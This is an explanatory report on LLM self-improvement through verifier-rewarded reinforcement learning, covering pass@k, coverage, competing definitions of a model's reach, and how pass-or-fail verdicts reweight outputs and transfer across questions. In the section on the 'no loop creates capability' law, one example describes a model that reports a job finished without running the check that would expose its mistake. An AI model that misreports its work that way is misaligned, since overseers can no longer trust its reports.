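# Can a model improve beyond its base capabilities without outside data, and do verifiers only select?

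## The claim and the training loop it is about

A large language model produces text one small piece at a time, choosing each piece using probabilities it learned from a large amount of existing text. Self-improvement means using a model's own outputs to improve it. In *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models*, Yang, Xerri and colleagues (2026) define it as learning in which a model enhances its own capabilities over repeated rounds, with no person annotating or correcting along the way. They give two reasons for the growing interest in it. Data from human experts is expensive and hard to scale up, and once a model is about as good as its human supervisors in a field, their feedback may no longer teach it much.

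People disagree about how far such a process can go. One view is that a model training on its own outputs can only rearrange abilities it already has, and that a program that checks those outputs helps find the good ones but adds nothing new to the model. Anything further would then have to come from people, experiments or new data.

The answer matters for forecasts of AI progress. METR (2026), an organization that evaluates frontier AI systems, studies recursive self-improvement (better models speeding up the making of still better models) to find out whether capabilities will start to grow faster. If the sceptical view is right, this process stalls when it runs out of outside data. If not, computing power alone might keep it going. The process does not yet run unaided. *Introducing RSI Bench* (Yi and Gosai, 2026), published in December, reports that the best model closed 29.7 percent of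 the gap between a working baseline and the best possible score on 45 AI research tasks.

### The loop in four steps

The loop starts from a base model, which means the model as it stands before the training in question begins. Take a small arithmetic question: pens cost $2 for three, so how much do twelve pens cost? One round of training then goes like this:

1. The base model answers the question several times. Since it draws its words at random, the answers differ. Suppose that four attempts end in 8, 24, 8 and 6.
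2. A verifier checks each attempt. In this case a few lines of code pull out the final number and compare it with an answer key, which holds the number 8.
3. Attempts that pass earn a reward of 1 and the others earn 0, so the rewards are 1, 0, 1 and 0.
4. A training algorithm adjusts the model so that attempts like the rewarded ones become more probable. The adjusted model then goes on to the next round.

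A verifier is any procedure that judges a model's output, and its verdict is only the pass or fail. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists symbolic verifiers (answer checkers, compilers, unit tests, proof checkers), learned verifiers, which are trained models, and hybrids that run tests and then have a model judge style or safety. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, uses the word more narrowly, for checks with some guarantee of soundness, and calls the rest judges. This report uses the wider sense because part of the question is whether a model can serve as its own verifier.

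In the arithmetic setting of *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), the checker checks only the final answer, so different solutions can earn the same reward. If one of the attempts above reached 8 by counting four packs at $2 each, and the other by computing 12 − 2 × 2 for no good reason, both would pass. For code, the checker runs the program against tests.

An early version of the loop appeared in *STaR* (2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner. The model wrote out its reasoning for many problems, and the researchers fine-tuned it on the attempts that reached the right answer. For problems the model got wrong, they prompted it to justify the correct answer, and trained on those justifications too. Then they repeated the process.

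The current name, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a paper on open methods for training language models after their initial training. *Tulu 3* replaced the learned reward model of earlier methods with a verification function that gives a fixed reward for a correct answer and none otherwise. According to *The Past Is Not Past* (2026), RLVR has since become the dominant form of reinforcement learning for language models because its reward signals are so simple. Salvaggio's *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) credits RLVR with the shift in ability that many users noticed in early 2025.

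In step 4, a common training algorithm, Group Relative Policy Optimization, compares attempts at the same question with one another. It subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides by the standard deviation. In the pens example, the average and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so the two correct attempts score +1 and the other two score −1. Training pushes the model toward the correct attempts and away from the others. If all four attempts had failed, every reward would equal the average, and there would be no difference to learn from. The loop therefore needs at least an occasional success, and much of the later argument depends on this requirement. The STaR method had a similar requirement. Its starting model had to perform above chance, and GPT-2, a small model from 2019, could not start improving even on arithmetic.

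### Counting successes over many attempts

Whether a model "can" solve a task therefore depends partly on how often it may try. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability s, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − s)^k, and so

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, used the measure on Codex, an OpenAI model fine-tuned on public code. They wrote 164 short Python problems, each with unit tests, which run a program on known inputs and check the results. On one of these problems, a single attempt passed with probability 0.005, so at least one attempt would pass about 39 percent of the time in a hundred attempts and about 99 percent of the time in a thousand. Over the whole set, Codex solved 28.8 percent of the problems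 with one attempt each and 70.2 percent with a hundred.

In practice nobody knows s, and putting an estimate of it into the formula gives an answer that is too low on average. Chen, Tworek and their co-authors instead drew n = 200 samples per problem, counted the number c that passed, and computed the chance that k samples picked from the 200 would include a correct one:

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

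where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then averaged this over the problems. They also point out that pass@k describes what a user would get if an oracle who knew the tests picked the best of k answers. Without the oracle, or some other verifier, the user has k programs and no sure way to tell which one works.

### "No loop creates capability"

The sharpest recent statement of the sceptical view is "No loop creates capability; every gain is imported." It is the fifth of five "laws" in *System for Recursive Self-Improving Systems Themselves* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, September 2026), each given with a mechanism and an observation that would refute it. The report draws these laws from a survey of other systems and from its own work on MetaRSI-v1, a system in which a model works on its own failures. The model writes new training examples from its past attempts, edits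 the instructions, memory and tools around it, and, if its weights are open, retrains on the examples. The same model fills every role, with no stronger model to teach it.

Tan and colleagues begin by distinguishing competence that shows up somewhere in the model's attempts from competence that never does. They argue that outside teaching adds nothing for the first kind, because the model's own outputs would have supplied the same thing. For the second kind, they argue, the model cannot write its own teaching material because it lacks the necessary knowledge.

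One example is a model that changes something on a computer and reports the job finished without running the check that would have exposed its mistake. If its attempts show that it knows a check is required, skipping the check is a habit, and the model can write its own training examples in which it runs the check. If the failures that remain after this training come from a fact that appears in none of the model's attempts, more examples written by the same model will not supply that fact.

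The loop would not detect this because, according to the stated mechanism, a training example about a skill the model has never shown has the same format as a correct example, so it "trains like everything else". As a further safeguard, MetaRSI-v1 has the model solve each new item again without seeing the draft answer and discard items on which the two answers keep disagreeing. Tan and colleagues concede that this tests consistency and cannot establish correctness where the model lacks the knowledge. For example, a model with a wrong melting point for some alloy could write it into an item and then give the same wrong answer when it solves the item again.

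The law fails, its authors say, "if synthesis past the boundary measurably helps." To test this, researchers would choose a skill absent from the model's attempts, have the model write training material for it without outside help, train the model on that material, and look for improvement on held-out tasks. Tan and colleagues list this among the approaches unlikely to succeed. Researchers would also have to show that the skill was absent to begin with, which is hard because a model with a 0.005 chance of success per attempt fails all of 200 attempts about 37 percent of the time.

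### Two claims folded into one

The sceptical view combines two claims that need separate treatment.

The selection claim is that the verifier in step 2 of the loop only picks among candidates and adds no knowledge. Chen, Tworek and colleagues trained a variant of Codex on correct standalone functions, and it solved 37.7 percent of the problems with one sample. When they drew a hundred samples per problem, choosing the one the model gave the highest average probability solved 44.5 percent, and choosing one that passed the unit tests solved 77.5 percent. The claim is appealing because the model wrote every working program. But selecting with the tests solved 33 percentage points more of the problems than selecting by the model's own probabilities, and it is not obvious that the tests added no knowledge.

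A model's closure is everything it can obtain from what it already has by operations such as sampling, search and composition. The meaning of the term varies with which operations count. According to the import claim, which is about the loop as a whole, any capability beyond the closure must come from information outside the loop.

A person can accept either claim without the other. Someone might think that verifiers only filter, but that a model can build new abilities by combining old ones over many rounds, without anything from outside. Someone else might think that new capability always comes from outside, and that verifiers are one of the main ways it gets in. Different evidence would also count against each claim. Tan and colleagues' refutation condition tests the import claim, and a positive result would leave open what verifiers do.

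In their strict forms, the claims conflict, and the MetaRSI report shows how. In the section that prepares the fifth law, Tan and colleagues list the kinds of outside information that a loop can take in. They include a verifier's ruling alongside a retrieved document, an instrument reading and a note from a paid expert. But if a ruling counts as outside information, the verifier has added something, which contradicts the strict claim that verifiers only select.

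The verifier was the only external signal in the report's experiments, and one round raised the model's average score by 10.9 points. Taken literally, "every gain is imported" means that those points came in through the verifier. But Tan and colleagues also divide a self-improvement result into amplified and imported parts, which would let them class the 10.9 points as amplification of skills the model already had. On that reading, the verifier supplied information about which attempts were good, but not the skill to produce them. That position may be workable, but it requires a distinction between information and capability that the law's wording omits.

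The same ambiguity appears in *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (2026), which also defends the view that closed loops stall. In its experiments, a system had to recover a hidden mechanism. When the system trained on its own evidence, its accuracy on an external test stayed at about 0.54, even though it kept agreeing with itself. With an independent verifier in the loop, accuracy reached 0.99. One can cite this result in support of the import claim, since the closed loop stalled, but it is awkward for the selection claim, since the verifier made the difference between the two conditions.

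The question is hard to settle partly because researchers disagree about what counts as part of the loop. Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement refers to. For Yang and colleagues, a process can count as self-improvement even if it relies on separate verifiers or teacher models, provided it runs without people once it has started. A gain from a test suite is then self-improvement by their definition, while Tan and colleagues' accounting would arguably treat the same gain as an import.

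What a verifier contains also matters. The answer key in the pens example contains the number 8, so somebody already knew the answer. A test suite contains conditions that a correct program must meet, but its author may not have had a program that meets them. A proof checker contains only the rules of a formal logic, and can accept a proof that nobody had thought of. If the model could apply those rules itself, line by line, it would reach the same verdict, and it would be hard to name anything that came from outside the model.

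## What it means for a task to lie within a base model's reach

The import claim is about capabilities beyond a model's closure, so it has no definite meaning until someone defines the closure's boundary. Researchers define that boundary in at least four ways, and the claim can be true under one definition and false under another.

Suppose a model adds two 6-digit numbers almost without error but fails at 20 digits. It tends to lose its place in long sums, so it gets each of the 20 columns right only half the time, independently of the others. Ignoring a possible final carry, it gets the whole sum right with probability (1/2)^20, or about one in a million. Is 20-digit addition within this model's reach?

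### Exact support

At each step, a language model computes a score for every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by dividing exp(z) for each token, where z is the token's score, by the sum of exp(z) over all tokens. The exponential of a finite number is greater than zero, so every token gets some probability. The probability of a whole answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities at each step. Every finite answer the generation rules permit therefore has positive probability, as Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Invisible Leash?*. The set of all such answers is the model's exact support.

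This set contains the correct 20-digit sum and every proof that fits within the output limit. If closure means exact support, nothing of interest lies outside the closure, and the import claim is empty. The definition also doesn't distinguish good models from bad ones, because a network with random weights has the same exact support as a trained one.

Common sampling settings shrink the support. Wu and colleagues sampled with a setting that keeps only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a total probability of 95 percent, and gives the rest zero probability. Some correct answers then become impossible to sample until the setting is changed. If we define the closure as this truncated support, the import claim is false, but for an uninteresting reason, since changing the setting can move a task across the boundary without the model learning anything.

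### Success within a budget

A more useful definition sets a threshold. For a given question, let s be the probability that one sampled answer passes the verifier. Wu and colleagues define the accessible-question set at threshold ε as all questions with s > ε. For the example model, 20-digit addition is inaccessible at a threshold of one in ten thousand but accessible at one in ten million.

Since nobody can observe s directly, experimenters sample n answers per question and record which questions get at least one success. A model's reach is the set of tasks it solves at least once within a stated sampling budget. The chance that a question enters this set is pass@k with k = n. Wu and colleagues used up to 8,192 samples per question on mathematics benchmarks. That budget would give the example model a 0.8 percent chance of solving a given 20-digit sum, and three million samples would raise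 the chance to 94 percent.

If a model solves a question with probability s on each attempt, all n attempts fail with probability (1 − s)^n. This equals 0.05 when s = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or just under 3/n. If s were any larger, n straight failures would occur less than 5 percent of the time, so 3/n is an upper limit on s at 95 percent confidence. For 8,192 failures, the limit is about one in 2,700. That many failures is strong evidence against an s of one in a thousand, but is compatible with one in a million and with zero. Lowering the limit to one in a million would take three million failures. Among 1,000 questions with s at one in 2,700, about 50 would by chance show no success in 8,192 attempts.

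A success can also mislead, because a model given many attempts can hit the right answer by accident when there are few possible answers, as Qu (2026) warns in *Primitives and Paths*. Answers in the AIME, an American mathematics competition that Wu and colleagues include, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would almost certainly produce the right one at least once in 8,192 attempts. Qu recommends checking the reasoning in a random sample of the successful attempts and reporting how many were flukes. This hardly matters for 20-digit sums, where a random guess succeeds about once in 10^20 attempts.

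If closure means reach, the import claim becomes testable, and in its plain form it is false. Wu and colleagues show that training can move a question past the threshold by multiplying the odds of a correct answer by a constant, without changing the exact support. Multiplying the odds by one million would raise the success rate on the 20-digit sum from one in a million to about one in two. The model doesn't need to see a solved sum. The only outside input is the verdicts on its answers, which a short program can supply.

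A defender of the claim could reply that the verdicts are themselves imported, but that gives up the strict claim that verifiers only select. They could instead reply that the model could already add 20-digit numbers, only very rarely. But this counts any output with nonzero probability as within reach. The claim that the model must import whatever is beyond its reach is then empty, because a language model gives every possible output some probability.

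### Coverage and the cost of rare successes

The threshold matters in practice because rare successes take many attempts to find. If a training algorithm compares attempts in groups of 16, the example model would produce a group with a correct 20-digit sum about once in 65,000 groups, and the other groups would give the algorithm nothing to learn from. Theorists study this problem under the name coverage, which is roughly how much probability a base model assigns to good answers.

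Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025), in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*, measure it with a coverage coefficient:

C = the largest value, over all prompts x and responses y, of π\*(y | x) / π_base(y | x).

π_base gives the base model's probabilities, and π\* gives those of the best model that training could aim for, given a penalty for moving far from the base. Informally, C is the number of responses one must draw from the base model to get a good one. For the 20-digit sum, C is about one million.

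Their main negative result concerns algorithms that can use the model only by sampling from it. Unless such an algorithm checks the reward of a sizeable fraction of all possible responses, it must draw on the order of C samples, up to a cap that depends on the penalty. In the proof, a single hidden response earns a high reward. An algorithm can either search through the model's possible parameter settings, which takes exponentially many draws as their number grows, or keep sampling from the base model until the hidden response appears.

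Foster and colleagues note that an earlier algorithm, XPO, deliberately explores informative responses and needs a number of verdicts that does not depend on C. Poor coverage therefore makes learning require a lot of computation, even where few verdicts would be enough. This weakens the theorem's support for the import claim. A solved example from outside would spare the model a million draws, so outside data can replace computation, but the theorem does not show that outside data is the only way forward. Another limitation is that the results are for a simplified class of models, equivalent to training only a network's last layer.

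The search takes less computation if it can proceed piece by piece. Under further assumptions, Foster and colleagues replace the coefficient for complete answers with one for single tokens. In the addition example, with one token per digit, the ratio is one million for the complete sum but 2 for each column.

In *The Coverage Principle*, Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ask how a base model gets its coverage. Their coverage profile, Cov_N, is the probability that an answer drawn from a target distribution, such as the training data, is at least N times as likely under the target as under the model. The profile determines how well best-of-N sampling works, where the model generates N answers and the one with the highest reward is kept. With on the order of N samples, this method falls short of the target's performance by about Cov_N, so a low Cov_N is both necessary and sufficient for it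 to come close to the target.

Cross-entropy loss, the usual measure of pre-training progress, can be a poor guide to coverage. The loss averages over answers, while coverage depends on the answers that the model underrates most. If an answer with a small true probability p never occurs in the training set, a model fitted to that data may give it probability zero. The average gap between the true probabilities and the model's is then infinite, though the model lacks coverage only for a fraction p of answers. In an experiment on graph problems, the average gap kept shrinking during training while coverage sometimes got worse. Coverage predicted success better than the average gap did when the model was sampled many times per problem.

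Chen and colleagues assume that the training data contain good answers to the task with reasonable probability, and they see little hope of good coverage otherwise. This comes close to the sceptical view, since a model's reach would then depend on its data. But the presence of good answers is an assumption of the theory, so if the training text contains almost no 20-digit sums, the theory neither guarantees that the model will give the right sum a useful probability nor proves that it won't.

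### Closure under composition

Another approach starts from the parts of a solution. Momennejad and Raileanu (2026), in *A Compositional Framework for Open-ended Intelligence*, take a finite set P of primitives, which are small reusable operations such as comparing two items, and a set C of operators for combining them, such as sequencing, branching and recursion. The closure L(P, C) is everything one can reach by repeatedly applying the operators to the primitives. Their example is the closure of 0 under the successor function, which adds one. This single element and single rule produce all the natural numbers. Similarly, a finite set of primitives has an unbounded closure if at least one operator is recursive and each result can serve as an input to the next step.

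Column addition has this structure. Its primitives are adding two digits and a carry, writing down the result, and moving one column to the left. A model that can perform and repeat these operations has sums of every length in its closure, even if it has never produced a correct 20-digit one. Going from 6 digits to 20 therefore requires no outside data.

A capability outside such a closure requires a new part, because no combination of the existing parts can produce it, so the import claim is true of it almost by definition. But the claim may rule out very little. If the primitives include reading, writing and comparing symbols, and the operators include loops and conditions, the closure contains every computable function. Momennejad and Raileanu therefore warn against judging a set of primitives by the size of its closure, since a badly chosen set can also have an infinite closure. They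 look for the smallest set whose closure covers the tasks of interest.

*Capability Safety as Datalog* (2026) gives a finite version of the idea, using Spera's definitions. Each rule has the form "a system with all the capabilities in S also gains those in T", and the closure of a starting set is the smallest set that contains it and that no rule can enlarge. For some rules, the system has all but one of the capabilities in S. Suppose the example model can add digits and carry, but cannot keep its place in a long number. Supplying that one skill would bring long addition into the closure, along with whatever long addition makes possible, such as long multiplication. It would be wrong to say that every gain here is imported, because the closure also gains several skills that nobody supplied.

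A model will not necessarily find a combination just because it exists. Qu therefore measures both how well a model performs each step when given the correct intermediate state and how often it produces a complete solution within a feasible budget. If both are high, the task is in what Qu calls the amplification regime, and training mainly makes existing successes more frequent. A model that performs the steps well but rarely completes the task is composition-limited. The example model belongs here if it handles single columns reliably when asked for one at a time. A model that does badly on both measures is acquisition-limited, and may need new data before reinforcement learning can help. Only the acquisition-limited case fits the import claim well, and even there Qu cautions that a low score on the steps may mean that the researcher has divided the task into the wrong steps.

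### Closure of a verification interface

Lu (2026), in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI*, defines reach by the system that checks the work rather than the model that does it. A system's description specifies what counts as a correct answer, what auxiliary data ("support") the system may use, which records of its work it may submit, and how the final checker decides. A task is in the system's native reach if there is an answer that the checker would accept with the default support. It is in the closure frontier if there is an answer that the checker would accept with some permitted support. The frontier is the whole set of such tasks, not just its edge. Both definitions require only that an acceptable answer exist, however unlikely the model is to find it.

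In one of Lu's examples, the rules limit how many variables an answer may refer to, with a default limit and a higher optional one. An equivalent rule for addition might require the model to work column by column, with space for 6 columns by default and 12 on request. The native reach is then sums of up to 6 digits, and the frontier is sums of up to 12. A 20-digit sum lies outside the frontier for every model, including one that can add perfectly.

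Lu's containment theorem compares a system with its successor. Suppose that two conditions hold:

- For any given record, the new checker accepts no task that the old checker would have rejected.
- The old rules already permitted, with some choice of support, every record that the successor can submit by default.

The successor's native reach then lies inside the old frontier, so a proved escape must break one of these conditions. The proof must identify a task outside the old frontier that the successor can now get accepted, and show that every record that earns this acceptance is one that the old rules excluded or the old checker would have rejected. The theorem, which Lu describes as elementary, is useful because it makes clear what someone claiming an expansion has to prove, and that a higher benchmark score is not enough.

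In the addition example, training the model to find correct sums more often improves its search but changes neither its native reach nor its frontier. Raising the default from 6 columns to 12 expands the native reach within the old frontier, which Lu calls internalization. Raising the maximum to 20 expands the frontier. Moving an unchanged check from one part of the system to another does none of these things, because the system accepts the same tasks as before.

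On this definition, reinforcement learning with fixed rules and a fixed checker never extends the closure, even if it turns a one-in-a-million success into a certainty. Extending it requires a change to the interface, but that change can simply relax a restriction, so this requirement differs from the import claim, though the two sound alike. In Lu's own program-repair experiment, raising the limit to 20 columns gave the model no information about how to add.

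The framework also requires a checker that never accepts a wrong answer. Lu illustrates this with a program that looks up an item by its position in a three-item list and should return a default value for any position outside the list. A checker that tests only positions 0, 2, 3 and 4 accepts a repair that still fails at −1, so the answers it accepts don't show which tasks are within the system's reach.

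### An argument that switches definitions

Tan and colleagues call a loop that takes in no outside information a "closed amplifier", whose ceiling is "the best arrangement of what was already present." This describes a closure under composition, the set of everything that can be built by combining existing parts, which may be infinite. Yet their practical test for whether a capability lies beyond the ceiling is whether it ever appears in the model's attempts, which is a test of reach. Their argument that a model cannot write its own lessons for a capability that never appears assumes that closure and reach have the same boundary.

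A model that has never shown a capability may still have the means to build it. The example model would probably fail a 20-digit sum 8,192 times in a row. But it can add 5-digit numbers, so it could split each 20-digit number into four blocks, add the blocks from right to left and carry between them. That would give it correct training examples of a task outside its reach. If a researcher has to suggest the splitting, the suggestion is outside information, though much less than a collection of solved sums would provide. The argument that a model needs outside data to improve is stronger for a fact such as the melting point of an alloy, if the model has nothing from which to work it out.

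### Three ways to exceed the training distribution

"Exceeding the training distribution" is ambiguous in a similar way. In the weakest sense, it means producing text that was not in the training data, which even a program that prints random digits can do. There are about 8 × 10^39 ordered pairs of 20-digit numbers, far more than any training set could hold, so almost every sum of two such numbers that a model writes is new, whether or not it is correct.

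A model can also be more reliable than its data. Chen and colleagues use the example of a data distribution that gives a correct answer 10 percent of the time. If a model matched it exactly and a perfect verifier picked from 44 independent attempts, the chosen answer would be correct 99 percent of the time, more often than any source in the data. Training on the verified answers can then make single attempts more reliable.

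Forecasts of self-improvement depend mostly on a stronger sense, which is success on tasks longer or harder than those in the data. Such a claim has to specify which data. If a training loop uses only 6-digit sums and the model then solves 20-digit sums, it has gone beyond the loop's questions but may not have gone beyond its pre-training text. That text could include 20-digit sums and almost certainly includes explanations of column addition.

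Greater reliability can also lead to success on longer tasks. If training raises the example model's accuracy on each column of a long sum from 50 to 99 percent, its chance of getting all 20 right rises from one in a million to 82 percent. The model now usually solves a sum it almost always got wrong, even though it has only become about twice as reliable at a step it already got right half the time.

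## What a pass-or-fail check does to a model's outputs

The best support for the selection claim, that a verifier only picks among candidates, comes from the mathematics of a single question.

### Filtering and reward training as reweighting

Let p(y) be the probability that the base model gives the answer y to some question, and let s be the total probability of the answers that pass. Suppose we draw answers until one passes and keep that one. The kept answer then follows the distribution

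p(y | pass) = p(y) / s if y passes, and 0 if it fails.

Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, calls this the filtered model and gives a toy example with five possible answers. Their base probabilities are 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and the first three pass. The passing probabilities sum to s = 0.5, so filtering doubles them to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36 and sets the other two to zero. The second answer is 2.2 times as probable as the first both before and after filtering. An answer that started with probability zero would stay at zero.

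Reinforcement learning can lead to the same place. Let R(y) be 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail, and let π be the model's distribution after training. A common objective is to maximize

E_π[R(y)] − (1/β) KL(π ‖ p).

The first term is the pass rate. The second is a penalty for moving away from the base model, where KL(π ‖ p), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of log(π(y)/p(y)) over answers drawn from π. A larger β means a weaker penalty. To find the best π, Wu and colleagues define

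π_β(y) = p(y) exp(βR(y)) / Z, with Z = 1 − s + s·e^β,

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. Substituting this into the definition of the divergence gives

KL(π ‖ π_β) = KL(π ‖ p) − β E_π[R(y)] + log Z,

so the objective equals (log Z − KL(π ‖ π_β)) / β. A divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. The objective is therefore highest when π = π_β.

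This optimum multiplies the probability of every passing answer by the same factor, e^β/Z, and that of every failing answer by 1/Z. The odds of passing therefore rise by a factor of e^β, and π_β approaches the filtered model as β grows. A β of about 13.8 would give the millionfold increase in odds that the example model needs on the 20-digit sum. But an answer with p(y) = 0 still has probability zero, whatever the value of β.

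Wu and colleagues also prove that this ideal reweighting never lowers pass@k, since s can only go up. Yet in their measurements, trained models lost successes on more questions than they gained them on. Dymetman offers an explanation. Without the penalty, a model that repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that spreads its probability over all of them. The penalty favors the filtered model, but a real network usually cannot represent that distribution exactly. Among the distributions it can represent, a weak penalty makes a high pass rate count for more than similarity to the filtered model. In the toy example, the optimizer then selects a candidate that passes 98 percent of the time but puts 88 percent of its probability on one answer, over a candidate that passes 93 percent of the time and nearly keeps the filtered proportions. This kind of failure makes training worse than a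 plain filter, and it doesn't support the idea that training adds new answers.

### When every attempt fails

A language model gives every possible answer some probability, so the rule that zero stays zero does not bind it directly. A similar limit arises from sampling. For G attempts with rewards r₁ to r_G, the score that Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) gives to attempt i, called its advantage, is

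Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / (σ + ε).

Here r̄ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Ignoring some refinements, the algorithm then changes the model's parameters in the direction

Σ Aᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ),

where ∇ log π(yᵢ) is the direction that makes attempt i more probable. If all the attempts fail, every rᵢ is 0 and so is r̄. Every advantage is then 0, and the whole sum vanishes. As Cai, Fang and colleagues point out in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), the questions that most need new ways of reasoning are the ones that give no reward signal.

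With s = 0.001 and G = 16, all the attempts in a group fail with probability 0.999^16, or about 98 percent. Most of the other groups contain a single success, whose advantage is about 3.9, while each failure gets about −0.26, so a rare success has a large effect. Rewarding the model for pass@k instead of single attempts would not remove the problem. *POPE* (2026), a study of learning on hard problems, notes that pass@k depends only on the single-attempt success rate, so this change helps only where that rate is above zero.

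### How many bits a verdict carries

A verifier writes no answers, but a simple case suggests that it can still add knowledge. Suppose a computer has a ten-bit password, and a model guesses uniformly among the 1,024 possibilities, so its chance of success is s = 1/1024. The model can already produce the password occasionally, and the login check only accepts or rejects guesses. But after training on the guess that passes, the model produces the password reliably, and the information about which guess was right can only have come from the verdicts.

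We can measure how much it learned. The divergence of the filtered model from the base model, with logarithms to base 2, is the sum over passing answers of

(p(y)/s) · log₂((p(y)/s) / p(y)) = (p(y)/s) · log₂(1/s),

which adds up to log₂(1/s). For the password this is 10 bits, exactly the length of the password. Wu and colleagues show that no distribution that always passes is closer to the base model than this.

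A single verdict carries much less. Its information is at most the binary entropy of the pass rate,

H(s) = −s log₂ s − (1 − s) log₂(1 − s),

which is about 0.011 bits at s = 1/1024. The model needs 1,024 guesses on average to find the password. Each failure is almost certain in advance and carries only 0.0014 bits, while the pass carries 10. A typical search therefore collects about 1.4 bits from all its failures together and the rest from one success.

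*Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) derives that a pass-or-fail verdict gives the most information, one bit, when the pass rate is 50%. In a group of eight attempts, two passes give about 0.81 bits per attempt, and one pass gives about 0.54.

These figures are upper limits, because they assume that the model knows its pass rate but cannot judge any particular answer. If the task were to find the factors of a number, a model that multiplied its guesses together would know the verdict in advance, so it would gain no information from receiving it. Whether the multiplication itself adds knowledge is a separate question, to which a theorem called the data processing inequality is relevant. But a model does gain information from the verdict whenever it did not already know which answer was right. The verifier writes nothing, but the selection claim is wrong to infer from this that it adds no information.

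Even a few bits of information about the verifier can matter. *Probe with Participation Trophies* proves that choosing among N fixed candidates conveys at most log₂ N bits about the verifier, so picking the best of eight training runs conveys at most three. It also points out that this bound does not limit the improvement, since one bit is enough to choose between a perfect candidate and a poor one.

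### Effects on questions nobody checked

The derivations above treat each question as having a separate distribution. A real model uses the same parameters for every question, so rewarding an answer to one question also changes the answers to others. The trained model's outputs may therefore not be just a selection from the old model's outputs, even if the verifier only selects among samples.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, work out how this happens in a simplified model. The model first picks a strategy z from a fixed library and then writes an answer using it. Each question has a fixed list of numerical features, and the strategy's score is a weighted sum of them. Training changes the weights only along the features of the training questions, so a new question x′ inherits each change in proportion to its overlap c(x′, xᵢ) with training question xᵢ.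 This gives

π_after(z | x′) ∝ π_before(z | x′) × Πᵢ [π_after(z | xᵢ) / π_before(z | xᵢ)]^c(x′, xᵢ),

where Πᵢ means the product over all the training questions.

Small effects from many training questions can add up. Suppose 25 training questions each overlap the new question by 0.2, and training has made some strategy 16 times more probable on each of them, relative to other strategies. Its relative probability on the new question then rises by a factor of 16^(25 × 0.2) = 16^5, or about a million. A strategy that the base model almost never used on the new question could become the trained model's usual one, even though no verifier judged an answer to that question.

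The transfer can also do harm. As the penalty approaches zero, the trained model uses only the strategies with the most support from training, choosing among them on the new question as the base model would. If none of them works on that question, the model can no longer solve it. According to *POPE*, the mechanisms that carry progress between related problems can also hinder learning during training when the problems have little in common or differ greatly in difficulty. *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training* (2026) describes training that improves performance on easy problems but makes little or no progress on harder ones.

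Decugis, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Don't Let Gains FADE* that most of a model's improvement on a task is transfer from training on other tasks. They trained a model on software engineering tasks, and its single-attempt success rate rose from 0.44 to 0.74 on those tasks and from 0.44 to 0.77 on tasks from a separate benchmark. During training, the model did as well on training tasks it was seeing for the first time as on those it had already practiced.

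*Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example* (2025) reports a more extreme case. Accuracy on the only training problem levelled off within 100 steps, but accuracy on the test problems kept rising. After millions of attempts, the model's answers to the training problem mixed the correct calculation with unintelligible text in several languages, while its answers to test problems stayed normal and accurate. Filtering the answers to one problem could not by itself have improved the answers to all the others.

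Cheng and colleagues also looked for changes in strategy. They trained a model on mathematics problems and compared it with its base model on 240 questions from six benchmarks, collecting 16 answers per question from each model. A language model sorted the answers by strategy. The trained model used an average of 2.66 strategies per question, compared with 3.24 for the base model. But 12.7 percent of the trained model's answers used a strategy that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. On one programming question, all 16 base answers compared pairs of positions directly, while 11 of the trained model's answers used binary search, a faster method that halves the search range at each step. The training problems contained no programming, so this change transferred from the mathematics training.

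However, 16 samples cannot show that the base model lacked a strategy. A strategy it uses 5 percent of the time would be missing from all 16 about 44 percent of the time. The theory does not show that training creates strategies either, since its library of strategies is fixed and its formula multiplies the probability the base model already gave each one. The evidence does rule out the idea that training works like a separate filter on each question, because verdicts on some questions change which strategies the model uses on others. The size of the change depends on how the model represents the questions.

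### Retraining on verified outputs

Some training loops use the verifier only as a filter. The model generates data, the verifier discards what fails, and researchers train the model on the rest. Without this filtering, repeated training on a model's own outputs can make it steadily worse, which researchers call model collapse.

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues gave an early demonstration, in *Beyond Model Collapse*, that filtering can do more than prevent collapse. They trained a network on 200,000 examples to predict the eigenvalues of 5 × 5 matrices, which are numbers that describe how a matrix stretches space. It was 67 percent accurate, counting predictions within 2 percent of the truth as correct. The network then generated 12 million examples. It could not itself distinguish its good predictions from its bad ones, but a verifier kept the roughly 20 percent that were within 1 percent of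 the truth. A network trained on these reached 95 percent accuracy.

The verifier need not be perfect. Suppose it keeps a correct answer with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ. For a simple classification problem with very many dimensions, Feng and colleagues prove that training on the kept data gives the best possible classifier if the generator's accuracy exceeds

1 / (1 + φ/ψ).

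This means the kept data must contain more correct answers than wrong ones. With φ = 0.9 and ψ = 0.3, the threshold is 25 percent, so a generator that is right 30 percent of the time would be good enough. A stronger model is not necessarily a better verifier, though. Feng and colleagues found that using a Llama 3 model to select news summaries written by a Llama 2 model did not help, even though Llama 3 was better at the task.

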